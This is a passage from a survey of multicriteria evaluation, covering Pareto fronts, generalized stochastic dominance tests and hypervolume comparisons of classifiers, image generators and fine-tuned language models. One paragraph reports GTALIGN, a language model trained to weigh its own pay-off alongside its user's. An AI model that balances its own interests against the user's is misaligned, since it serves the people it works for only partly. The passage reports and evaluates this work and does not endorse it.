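Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, cite a simpler formula, (ln n)^(d−1)/(d − 1)!, which becomes accurate as n grows with d fixed but is inaccurate for lists of ordinary length. With 100 systems and five criteria, it gives 19 instead of 44.

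With d criteria, one given system dominates another with probability 1/2^d. A list of 100 systems has 9,900 ordered pairs, so with 13 criteria we should expect 9,900/8,192, or about 1.2, cases of dominance. Ilienko and Jin prove that the threshold at which dominance almost disappears is about 2 log₂ n criteria for n systems, which is 13.3 for 100 systems. If the number of criteria falls further and further below this threshold as n grows, the number of dominated systems grows without limit. If it rises further and further above the threshold, the probability that even one system is dominated goes to zero. Squaring the number of systems only doubles the threshold.

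### Correlated criteria

Real criteria are rarely independent. If cost and error were independent, an average of 2.6 out of seven systems would be on the front. In the running example, five of the seven are on it, because the cheaper systems tend to make more errors. The front contains only one system when two criteria rank all the systems in the same order, and every system when the two orders are opposite.

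For two criteria whose scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ (both scored so that smaller is better), the probability that one of two random systems dominates the other is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

If two systems are drawn independently and their scores on two criteria are jointly normal, the probability that one dominates the other is one half when the criteria are independent, two thirds when their correlation is 0.5 and one third when it is −0.5. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) measures how often random pairs of solutions to artificial problems are incomparable, and reports that even small correlations, which arose by chance when the problems were generated, had an effect.

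*Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses a case where the criteria conflict strongly. Higher scores are better, but a system's scores on all d criteria add up to at most 1, so a system that is outstanding on one criterion must be poor on the rest. The paper counts records, which are systems that no earlier system dominates. Among n systems, the number of records grows like n^(1−1/d), much faster than a power of ln n. For 100 systems on two criteria, the paper's formula gives about 30 records. Independent scores would give about 14, the same as the size of the front for independent scores on three criteria, because the release date acts as a third criterion. The final front would have about 17 systems under this kind of conflict and 5 with independent scores.

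The number of criteria is therefore only a rough guide to how many systems are on the front. A second accuracy test that closely resembles the first may add few systems, while a criterion that conflicts with accuracy may add many.

Long fronts were first a problem for search algorithms, which have to choose which candidates to keep. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2009) compared ways of ranking the members of a front on problems with 5 to 20 criteria, correlated to varying degrees. The best methods were usually simple variants of average ranking, which ranks the candidates on each criterion and averages the ranks.

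Average ranking is less suitable for evaluation than dominance, because adding a third system can reverse the order of two others. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five tests. One classifier scores 0.8 on three tests and 0.6 on the other two, and another scores 0.6 on the three and 0.8 on the two. The first has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. If we add a third classifier that scores 0.9 on the three tests and 0.7 on the two, the first classifier's average rank becomes 2.4 and the second's 2.2, so the second now ranks higher. Whether one system dominates another depends only on the scores of those two.

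### Three ways to combine data sets

When researchers test systems on many data sets, they also have to decide what dominance over the whole collection means. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 80 data sets from OpenML, a platform where users share test results. The criteria are accuracy, training time and the time needed to classify new cases. The classifiers include CART, which builds a single decision tree, and the support vector machine (SVM), which separates the categories with a boundary.

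| Result on a single data set | Number of data sets |
|---|---|
| CART better on all three criteria | 27 |
| CART dominates, but with a tie | 9 |
| SVM more accurate, CART faster in at least one way | 41 |
| CART more accurate, SVM faster in at least one way | 3 |
| SVM dominates | 0 |

The strictest rule requires one classifier to dominate the other on every data set. The two are incomparable under this rule, because neither dominates the other on 44 data sets. The rule is much like comparing classifiers on 240 criteria, one for each combination of data set and measure, so it almost never removes a classifier from the front.

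A second rule is to average each criterion over the data sets and compare the averages. Under this rule, CART dominates SVM. Its average accuracy is 83.1 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for SVM, and it takes about a ninth of the training time and half the classification time. Averaging settles more comparisons, but it requires scores that mean the same thing on every data set. A few very large data sets can also determine the average running time.

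The third rule counts wins on individual data sets or questions. CART wins 36 to 0, with 44 undecided. Counts don't require a common scale, but they ignore the size of each win. They can also produce a cycle. Suppose dominance ranks A above B above C on the first question, B above C above A on the second, and C above A above B on the third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two questions to one.

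In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use counts of this kind to evaluate a language model they trained to consider both its user's interests and its own. Each response receives two scores. The user's score gives a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.2 to length and 0.3 to the delay caused by reasoning. The model's score gives 0.4 to quality, 0.2 to length and 0.4 to whether the model reasoned correctly in a prescribed format, which includes a table of pay-offs for both sides. A win on a question means doing better on these two scores.

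Quality and length enter both scores, so dominance is more common than it would be with independent criteria. If the four ingredients varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between the scores would be about 0.65, and with normal scores one response would dominate the other in about 72 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for independent scores. The model's score also rewards the format taught in training, which puts a rival that answers equally well without a table of pay-offs at a disadvantage.

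Zhu and colleagues' formula for the frontier also includes weakly optimal points, such as a response that ties with another on the user's score but does worse on the model's. Such ties can easily occur, because two responses with the same answer quality, length and delay differ only in the model's score. A count of frontier members can therefore include dominated responses.

### Generalized stochastic dominance

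Two papers by Jansen and colleagues develop a fourth rule, generalized stochastic dominance (GSD). It uses the whole distribution of scores over the data sets and, unlike a weighted sum, does not require choosing weights.

First, one divides the criteria into two kinds. On a cardinal criterion, the size of a difference is meaningful, so a rise in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 equals one from 0.85 to 0.90. On an ordinal criterion, only the order of the values matters. Jansen and colleagues treat running time as ordinal because it depends on the computer, and sort the times into ten categories.

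The next step is to define the compatible utility functions. A utility function u gives each combination of scores a single number, and it is compatible if it meets two conditions:

- A combination that dominates another has a higher utility.
- One improvement raises utility at least as much as another if it gains at least as much on every cardinal criterion and, on every ordinal criterion, covers the whole range that the other covers.

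For example, moving from (0.80, slow) to (0.90, fast) must be worth at least as much as moving from (0.85, medium) to (0.90, fast). The 2023 paper stated the second condition for cardinal criteria only. Under that version, a gain in speed alone would count the same as no gain, which contradicts the first condition. The 2024 version corrects this. The error does not affect the 2023 experiments because all their criteria were cardinal.

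Every function of the form

u = w × accuracy + v(speed)

is compatible if w is positive and v rises with speed. The functions differ in how much accuracy they would give up for speed, which is the judgement that a weighted sum would fix in advance.

Classifier A then dominates classifier B if A's average utility over the data sets is at least as high as B's under every compatible function. The dominance is strict if A's average is also higher under at least one of them. There are infinitely many functions to check, but a linear program can find the one least favourable to A. If A's average is at least as high as B's under that function, A dominates B. The GSD front consists of the classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates.

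A can therefore dominate B only if A's average accuracy is at least as high as B's. For each speed category, A must also reach that speed or better on at least as many data sets as B does. These requirements are far weaker than beating B on every data set.

Jansen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three invented classifiers and four equally likely data sets:

| Data set | C1 | C2 | C3 |
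|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| D2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| D3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| D4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 dominates C1 on every data set. C3 is better than C2 on D1 and D2 and worse on D3 and D4, so the Pareto front over all four data sets is {C2, C3}. But if we ignore which result came from which data set, C2 and C3 have three results in common: (0.75, slow), (0.85, fast) and (0.91, fast). The fourth is (0.96, slow) for C2 and (0.99, slow) for C3. C3 therefore has the higher average under every compatible function, so the GSD front is {C3}.

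The conclusion suits a user who must choose one classifier before knowing the data set, but not a user whose data resemble D4, where C3 has an accuracy of 0.75 and C2 has 0.96. C2 is on the Pareto front, so it remains an option for such users.

Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD front lies inside the Pareto front over all data sets. If one classifier dominates another on every data set, every compatible function gives the first a higher utility on each, and therefore a higher average. GSD can thus remove classifiers from the Pareto front but never add any. The same holds for the empirical versions of both fronts, computed from a sample of data sets.

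They present GSD as a compromise between the Pareto front and a weighted sum, but do not compare it with dominance of averages. That comparison is easy to make from the average scores they report for two experiments:

| Comparison | Classifiers | Pareto front over all data sets | Empirical GSD front | Front of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenML | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
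| PMLB | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In the first two rows, both methods select the same classifiers, so most of the gain over the Pareto front comes from no longer requiring a win on every data set. In the third row, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, has the best average on all three criteria but GSD-dominates only one of its five rivals, so GSD can be much more conservative than a comparison of averages. On an ordinal criterion, even a classifier with a good average must reach each category at least as often as its rival to GSD-dominate it.

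### The permutation test

An empirical GSD front describes only the data sets in the sample. To draw conclusions about a wider population, Jansen and colleagues test whether a classifier C belongs to the population's GSD front. Their null hypothesis is that C is not on that front, meaning that at least one rival dominates it. To reject this hypothesis, they must separately reject, for every rival, the claim that it dominates C.

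For each rival, the test statistic is

d = min over u of [average u(rival) − average u(C)],

where u runs over the compatible functions, scaled from 0 to 1. If the rival dominates C in the sample, d is zero or more. A value far below zero means that some compatible function puts C well ahead.

To set the threshold for d, the test pools the score vectors of both classifiers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of equal size and recomputes d. It rejects the claim that the rival dominates if the original d falls in the lowest 5 per cent of the recomputed values. Under some technical conditions, the probability of recognising a true member of the front approaches 1 as the number of data sets grows.

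The reshuffling ignores that both classifiers ran on the same data sets. A hard data set usually lowers both scores, and the test treats this shared variation as noise. The test therefore probably rejects less often than it would if it swapped scores only within each data set.

An ordinary front keeps any system that no rival has been found to dominate, but because of its null hypothesis, this test admits a classifier only if there is enough evidence that no rival dominates it. Even then, the result shows only that some users with compatible preferences could reasonably choose the classifier, not that it is better than the others.

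### Experiments with classifiers

The 2023 paper compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection, using accuracy, area under the curve and Brier score, all cardinal measures. In this sample, gradient boosting, which builds many small trees in sequence, dominated the other seven. But in an earlier form of the permutation test, which looked for evidence of dominance instead of evidence against it, only one of the 56 ordered pairs of classifiers was significant at 5 per cent, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests.

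Jansen and colleagues then required every improvement to raise utility by at least 0.00001, which excludes functions that barely increase with some improvements. This made the test much more sensitive. They report that all seven other classifiers significantly dominated CART, and that gradient boosting also dominated four more. Some of these results are weaker than the paper suggests. Dividing the 5 per cent level by 56, the number of comparisons, would require the observed value to exceed more than 99.91 per cent of the reshuffled ones, and only four comparisons, all against CART, meet that threshold.

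They also ran simulations in which the true order of seven classifiers was known. Before any significance testing, GSD and average ranks recovered that order about equally well. The GSD tests did at least as well as a simple alternative that required a significant win on every criterion, and their advantage grew with more data sets and larger differences between classifiers.

The OpenML experiment compared SVM, random forest, CART, logistic regression, elastic net, gradient boosting (XGBoost) and k-nearest neighbours on 80 data sets. All seven classifiers are on the Pareto front. The empirical GSD front contains only random forest, CART and k-nearest neighbours, and CART dominates the other four.

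Jansen and colleagues then tested whether SVM belongs to the front. They rejected the hypotheses that k-nearest neighbours, gradient boosting, random forest and elastic net each dominate SVM, even after dividing the 5 per cent significance level by six, the number of comparisons. The test statistics for these four methods were between −0.34 and −0.44. The statistic was −0.05 for logistic regression and slightly above zero for CART, so they could not reject dominance by either. SVM's place on the front is therefore confirmed only when it is compared with the first four methods alone.

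Two other methods separated the classifiers less well. When accuracy was also treated as ordinal, no significant differences remained. Testing each criterion separately left all seven classifiers on the front, because none was significantly worse than another on all three criteria.

The other experiment used 62 data sets from PMLB, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, to compare a newer classifier called CRE with CART, random forest, SVM, k-nearest neighbours and elastic net. CRE compresses the rules from an ensemble of trees. The criteria were ordinary accuracy, accuracy after random changes to 20 per cent of the input features, and accuracy after similar changes to the category labels. The last two criteria were ordinal.

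Random forest dominated CRE in the sample, and the other five classifiers formed the empirical GSD front. For each of the five, the test did not reject the hypothesis that it dominates CRE, even without a correction for multiple tests. CRE's place on the population front is therefore unconfirmed, but the result doesn't prove that any of the five dominates CRE in the population. A developer who wants to show that a new method is competitive would need stronger evidence than these 62 data sets provide.

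### An application to generated text

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, apply the same test to decoding strategies, the rules a language model uses to choose each next word from the probabilities it calculates. For each of 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews, they compared the human continuation with five from Qwen 2.5 7B, a medium-sized open model. The one cardinal criterion was Q*Text, an automatic score for fluency, coherence and diversity. The two ordinal criteria were ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the paper's authors, who did not know where each text came from.

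| Source of text | Q*Text | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Top-p sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

For each of the five strategies, the test rejected the hypothesis that the strategy dominates the human text, so human writing belongs to the GSD front at the 5 per cent level. This conclusion is modest, given that the human texts had the best average on all three criteria. The test was designed to show only that no strategy dominated them, not that they were better. The result also provides little evidence about newer and larger models.

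GSD avoids having to weight Q*Text against the two ratings, but some choice of weights remains because Q*Text is itself a weighted combination of three measures. Treating fluency, coherence and diversity as separate criteria would have required fewer assumptions, but it would probably also have left more strategies incomparable.

### Are benchmark data sets a random sample?

All these tests assume that the data sets or prompts are independent random draws from one population, which is hard to defend for most benchmarks. As Jansen and colleagues acknowledge, researchers often know little about how a collection was assembled, and nobody has a method for sampling at random from all possible data sets. Many collections also contain related data sets, which provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones would.

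Their reply is to measure how many bad data sets a result could survive. Suppose that up to k of the s data sets came from some other, completely unknown distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. The robust version of the test assumes the worst about those k, both in the real comparison and in the reshuffled ones. In practice, a reshuffled value counts in favour of rejection only if it exceeds the real one by more than

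2k/(s − k).

If seven of the 80 data sets are suspect, this margin is 14/73, or about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 utility scale. SVM stays on the front alongside its four competitors with up to about seven suspect data sets. The comparison with elastic net fails first, while those with random forest and gradient boosting hold until about 11.

The result for human text is much less robust. Garces Arias and colleagues find that it holds only if no more than one of the 50 prompts deviates. They had reason to expect deviations, since the prompts came from two sources and the raters' standards may have shifted as they worked through 300 texts.

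This analysis only partly answers the objection, because it allows for a few unrepresentative data sets, however extreme, but not for a bias that affects the whole collection. OpenML may have such a bias, because its users choose the settings for the classifiers they upload. Jansen and colleagues note that the results may not show each method at its best, and that some methods depend more on careful tuning than others. If users tuned gradient boosting poorly on most of the 80 data sets, CART could dominate it in the sample, even with an allowance for seven bad data sets, without being the better choice for someone who tunes both properly.

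## Experiments that compare training methods by their fronts

Unlike the users who uploaded results to OpenML, researchers who compare training methods usually train all the models themselves, so they control the tuning. They can also use each method to train a set of models, some strong on one criterion and some on another, and then compare the sets' fronts.

### How a training method becomes a front

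One way to get several trade-offs from a method is to repeat the training with different weights on the criteria. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for language models, using six pairs of weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Another way is to train a single steerable model that takes the weights as an extra input. In *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) trained steerable classifiers and tested each at 25 settings.

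The researchers then score every model or setting on each criterion and discard the dominated ones. Some criteria are direct measurements, such as error rates. Others are scores from other models, as in *APEX* (2026), a study of image generation in which automatic scorers rate pictures for qualities such as beauty.

With two criteria, a plot is often enough to compare the fronts. With more, researchers depend on numbers such as hypervolume or IGD (the average distance from a target front). Nobody knows the true front, so the target is often a pooled front, made up of the models that no model from any method dominates. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used 16 criteria for a single traffic controller. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, used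 both hypervolume and IGD to compare ways of adapting language models to groups of users.

All five studies report hypervolumes, but they use very different reference points. Most of their criteria are scores where higher is better, so the reference point usually lies below the front.

| Study | Criteria | Reference point | What the hypervolume rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX*, final models | 4 | scores of the untrained base model | gains on every criterion at once; any other model counts for nothing |
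| *APEX*, checkpoints | 4 | scores from early in training | progress on every criterion since then |
| Tan and colleagues | 2 or 3 | worst value of each criterion over all experiments | distance from the worst models entered |
| Celik and colleagues | 2 | worst observed value plus 0.05 | the same, with some credit for the worst scorers too |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 or 3 | origin after min-max scaling | good scores relative to the scaled range |
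| Park and Sung | 5 or 16 | fixed limits, such as −10,000 on each criterion | staying within every limit; if the limits are distant, extreme policies |

### Measuring from the base model

The image study uses reinforcement learning to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. The model generates 24 pictures for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the weights on the criteria are fixed, the criterion whose scores vary most can take over the training. In this study, that criterion is text accuracy, which measures whether words in the picture are spelled as requested. The new method puts the criteria on a common scale and keeps adjusting their weights, giving more weight to criteria that the model responds to strongly, that conflict little with the others and that still have room to improve.

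| Training | Text accuracy | Human preference (PickScore) | Image quality (DeQA) | Aesthetic score | Hypervolume (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – |
| Text accuracy only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0 |
| PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.11 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 |

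Each method supplies only one final model, so its hypervolume is simply the product of its four gains over the base model. The last three scores are first divided by 26, 5 and 10 to bring them to a similar scale. For adaptive weights this gives

0.24 × 0.0504 × 0.07 × 0.053 ≈ 4.49 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 10.9 times the figure for fixed weights. *APEX* describes this lead as Pareto dominance, but the model with adaptive weights is less accurate on text than the one with fixed weights, so the two are incomparable. In fact, none of the four trained models dominates another.

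The factor of 10.9 is the product of four ratios: 0.83 for text, 1.46 for PickScore, 2.06 for image quality and 4.42 for aesthetics. The aesthetic ratio is large because fixed weights raised that score by only 0.12 points. If a second run had raised it by 0.24, still a small gain on a ten-point scale, the factor would have halved. All the results come from single runs, so the likelihood of such a change is unknown. The comparison also includes only equal fixed weights, and other fixed weights might have done better.

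The model trained only on text accuracy is the best at text but has a hypervolume of zero. The base model is the reference point, so a loss on any one criterion gives a model zero hypervolume, and this model lost 0.01 in image quality and 0.07 in aesthetic score. Someone who needs legible signs in their images might still prefer it.

*APEX* also compares ten checkpoints, or saved versions, from each of the two multi-criteria runs. The reference point, (0.38, 0.81, 0.60, 0.50) on the rescaled criteria, is worse than the base model on all four. The hypervolume is about 0.0010 with adaptive weights and 0.0003 with fixed ones, a ratio the paper reports as 3.2.

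Both the reference point and the sets of models changed between the two comparisons. We can separate the effects by computing the final models' hypervolumes from the early-training reference point. The order of the four trained models stays the same, but the lead of adaptive over fixed weights falls from 10.9 to about 2.3. The text-only model's hypervolume rises from zero to about half that of the model with fixed weights. So the ranking is more reliable than the size of the lead.

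At the same early point in training, removing any one of the three rules that set the weights lowers the hypervolume by 10 to 15 per cent. Each version was run only once, so this is weak evidence that all three rules are needed.

### Measuring from the worst model entered

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on two conversation datasets, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and BeaverTails. Small open reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer, scored each answer for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour.

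Ordinary weighted training adds up the signals from the criteria at each step, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another. Tan and colleagues' method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, shrinks the loss whenever the other criteria gain overall, because a temporary loss on one criterion may lead to a better model later. Suppose a word scores +1 for helpfulness and −0.8 for harmlessness. With equal weights, ordinary training gives a total of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. With the setting listed in the paper, Pareto-Lenient Consensus multiplies the loss by 2/(1 + e²), or about 0.24, which raises the total to about 0.40.

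The new method's hypervolume on BeaverTails was 31.7 per cent larger than that of RiC, which puts the desired reward levels in the prompt. With all three criteria, its hypervolume was about 19.2, compared with 14.2 for GAPO, which uses updates intended to improve every criterion. The following scores, for equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, show how hypervolumes depend on which models are included. The last two columns are marks out of ten from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

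| Model | Helpful (reward) | Harmless (reward) | Helpful (judge) | Harmless (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | 5.18 | 8.87 |
| RiC | 1.42 | −0.10 | 4.41 | 8.56 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.68 | −0.09 | 4.03 | 8.33 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.35 | 1.12 | 3.57 | 8.71 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |

(The paper appears to have swapped the labels of the last two models, since each does best on the reward that its label assigns to the other.)

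On the reward scores, the worst observed point is (−0.68, −1.23). Measured from there, the hypervolumes of the single models are 3.68 for the new method, 2.37 for RiC and 2.16 for GAPO. If the researchers had left out both Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models, and the model trained only for harmlessness, the worst helpfulness reward would have been RiC's own 1.42. RiC's hypervolume would then have fallen to zero, behind GAPO's 0.27, even though its answers were the same. The new method would have stayed first with 0.72, because it dominates both rivals.

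Tuning a method can matter as much as choosing one. Tan and colleagues varied the setting that controls how sharply their rule shrinks losses and added up the rewards for humour and helpfulness. The total was 2.68 at a setting of 0.01, 2.72 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. The lowest total came from 0.5, the value listed in their table of settings. This irregular pattern may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

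A pooled front also depends on which methods are compared. If one method's set is better than every other set, the pooled front consists entirely of that method's models, and its IGD is zero however far those models are from the true front. A low IGD therefore shows mainly that a method supplied much of the best set found so far. Yang and colleagues report an IGD of 0.00 in one result for their own method, which means its models include or nearly match every point on the target front.

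The study concerns users who can supply only 20 examples of their preferences. The method groups users whose preferences require similar updates, trains a shared starting point for each group, and adapts it to each user in a few more steps. The experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. One reward model scored all the criteria, which were helpfulness and safety on one data set, and helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness on the other.

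| Model and data | New method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.36 | 0.26 |

These hypervolumes are averages over the groups of users. Within individual groups, the new method had the highest or joint highest hypervolume in 22 of 24 comparisons. This consistency is more convincing than the smallest gaps, which are reported without error bars. But the comparisons share models, data and a reward model, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be.

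Some of the competing methods also performed poorly. For Llama on Fed-ChatbotPA, two of the adapted versions had average hypervolumes of only 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.51 for the model without any adaptation, so beating those two is weak evidence that a method is good.

Min-max scaling sets the lowest score on each criterion to 0 and the highest to 1. If the lowest score comes from the tested models, the origin is the worst observed point on a new scale, so adding a worse model moves it too.

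### A small margin beyond the worst score

Celik and colleagues place the reference point 0.05 beyond the worst observed value so that even the worst-scoring points can add to the hypervolume. They then divide the hypervolume by the area of the box between the reference point and an ideal point, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

The training method MOSEL splits a neural network into two parts. The lower part learns features of the data, and the upper part also receives the weights on the criteria. Each training step draws those weights at random and updates both parts, usually with a learning rate ten times as high for the lower part. The solution is provably Pareto stationary, which means that, to a first approximation, no small change to the network improves every criterion. A very different network can still dominate a stationary one, so experiments are needed as well as the proof.

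Four of the experiments examine the trade-off between error rate and unfairness, measured as the gap between groups, such as men and women, in the share of positive cases that the classifier recognises. The comparison methods are COSMOS (an earlier steerable method) and a 2016 method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that takes an ordinary classifier and adjusts its decision threshold for each group. The table shows average relative hypervolumes on test data over five runs.

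| Data set | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, Chebyshev | COSMOS | Adjusted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
| Default | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| FairFace | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

MOSEL's clearest win over COSMOS is on FairFace, a collection of photographs, where COSMOS produced only about two non-dominated settings. Adjusting an ordinary classifier's thresholds, the oldest and simplest method, was best on COMPAS and about as good as MOSEL on Default and FairFace. The evidence that MOSEL improves on COSMOS is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on careful threshold adjustment.

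Tuning again had a large effect. When training drew weights closer to equal, the weighted-sum version's score on COMPAS fell from 0.568 to 0.161. This drop was larger than any difference between the methods on that data set.

In another group of experiments, one network performs two tasks, such as recognising two overlapping items of clothing. The methods supply different numbers of models, which complicates the comparison. Adding a model to a set can never reduce its hypervolume, so MOSEL with 25 settings has an advantage over methods that supply a single model. Celik and colleagues did train one other method, PCGrad, five times with different weights. PCGrad had the largest hypervolume on two of the four data sets, with 0.179 against 0.171 for MOSEL on Multi-Fashion and 0.401 against 0.376 on a mixture of clothing and digits. On the same two data sets, MOSEL had the single setting closest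 to zero error on both tasks, so which method is better depends on the measure. MOSEL also trains much faster. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, PCGrad's five runs took nearly ten times as long as ordinary training, while MOSEL took no longer than ordinary training.

The effect of a fixed margin of 0.05 depends on the data set. On COMPAS, MOSEL's error rates run from 2.1 to 43.9 per cent, so the margin is about an eighth of the range. On Multi-Fashion, its best settings for the two tasks differ by less than one percentage point on either error rate. The margin is several times that difference, so the hypervolume there mostly measures how low the errors are and hardly reflects the variety of trade-offs.

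The paper also gives two very different relative hypervolumes for what appears to be the same result, the weighted-sum version of MOSEL on Multi-Fashion. The value is 0.171 in the comparison of methods and 0.683 in a later test of MOSEL's settings. Celik and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a change of reference point would account for it. MOSEL's error rate is about 17.5 per cent on each task, so it covers 17 per cent of the box if the reference error is 30 per cent and 68 per cent if it is 100 per cent. The same change would explain a similar discrepancy on the mixture of clothing and digits. If the reference point did change, the fourfold difference between the two figures is not an improvement in the method.

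### Fixed limits and sixteen criteria

Park and Sung fix their reference point in advance, so it doesn't depend on the methods being compared. In their main experiment, an algorithm controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction with 16 incoming lanes. Each lane is a criterion, scored by the negative of its total waiting time, and the reference point is −10,000 on every lane.

Learning a policy for every weighting of 16 criteria is hard, so the method first compresses them into four weighted averages. It chooses the averages so that a second network can reconstruct the 16 scores from them as accurately as possible. Every weight must be positive, which guarantees that no other policy dominates the chosen one on the original criteria. When Park and Sung dropped this requirement, the hypervolume fell to zero.

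The method can find only supported policies, because each one maximises a weighted sum of the 16 scores. It also cannot serve a user who wants a policy that considers only one lane, because each average includes all the lanes.

| Method | Traffic lights (× 10⁶¹) | Lunar lander (× 10⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, no compression | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Principal component analysis | 0 | 3.2 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 0 |
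| Non-negative principal components | 19.4 | 1.7 |
| New method | 166.9 | 25.6 |

The lunar lander has five criteria, including landing safely and saving fuel. Its reference point is 0 for landing and −100 for the others, so a policy that usually crashes adds nothing to the hypervolume. Park and Sung ran each method eight times, dropped the runs with the largest and smallest hypervolumes, and averaged the other six. The new method's lead in both experiments is much larger than the variation between runs.

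On the traffic problem, the new method's hypervolume is 37.9 times that of the uncompressed method, but this factor is hard to interpret because hypervolume multiplies differences across 16 lanes. A single policy scoring −1,059 on every lane would have the same hypervolume as the new method, and one scoring −2,876 would match the uncompressed method. The first policy is only about 25 per cent further than the second from the limit of −10,000 on each lane. Measured from zero, the second policy has 2.7 times as much waiting as the first, which is a large difference but much smaller than 38-fold.

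The factor also depends heavily on the limit. For these two imaginary policies, it would be:

| Reference value on every lane | Ratio of hypervolumes |
|---|---|
| −5,000 | about 20,000 |
| −10,000 | 38 |
| −20,000 | 5 |

The order is the same for each reference point because one policy dominates the other, but the order of incomparable sets could depend on the reference point. Park and Sung report hypervolumes for other reference points, as well as expected utilities, in an appendix.

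A zero is equally hard to interpret. Every policy from principal component analysis broke the limit on at least one lane, but a policy that did well on 15 lanes and badly on one would get the same zero as one that failed on all of them.

Park and Sung also report sparsity, which is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring scores on each criterion. They treat low sparsity as a sign of well-spread policies, and the new method's sparsity is far lower than the uncompressed method's. But a set of nearly identical policies would also have a sparsity close to zero, so sparsity is informative only alongside a measure of how much the set covers.

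### Whether the scores match what people want

These experiments can show that one method's models cover more trade-offs than another's on the chosen measures. The conclusion is safest when it rests on dominance, as when Pareto-Lenient Consensus dominated GAPO and RiC at equal weights. DeepSeek-V3.2, used as a judge independent of the reward models, also scored the Pareto-Lenient Consensus model above the same two models on both criteria.

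The two kinds of score put different models on the rest of the front. The reward models gave the model trained only for harmlessness by far the highest harmlessness score, 1.12 against 0.18 for the new method, so it belongs on the front. The judge rated the new method as more harmless, 9.28 to 8.71, so the harmlessness-only model is dominated. The model trained only for helpfulness is on the front instead, because of a 0.08-point lead in helpfulness that could easily be chance. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a method may overfit its reward models and that the field has no standard way to check.

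A model can also have high average scores and still give bad answers. Tan and colleagues print their models' replies to a user who asks whether to skip paying a ticket. The reply from the model trained with the new method begins, "Yes, ticket costs are a common form of unfair or unnecessary taxation", and then recommends paying all fees required by law. Neither a single example nor a hypervolume can show how common such answers are.

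Even when scores are accurate, a difference between them may not matter to anyone. *APEX* reports an aesthetic score 0.41 points higher than with fixed weights, but no test of whether people notice the difference. On COMPAS, the fairest setting of MOSEL's weighted-sum version almost closes the gap between the sexes but gets 44 per cent of cases wrong. A classifier that gave everyone the same prediction would have no gap. The MOSEL setting still raises the method's hypervolume, although it would be of little use to a court.

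## Public leaderboards that plot accuracy against cost

Public leaderboards rank finished systems for people who may want to use them. Many still rank by accuracy alone, but several now plot accuracy against cost and mark the Pareto front. The change came mainly with agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them use tools and work through a task in many steps. A single run can be expensive. SWE-Agent, which repairs software, had a cap of $4 per run, enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

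### Retry baselines for coding agents

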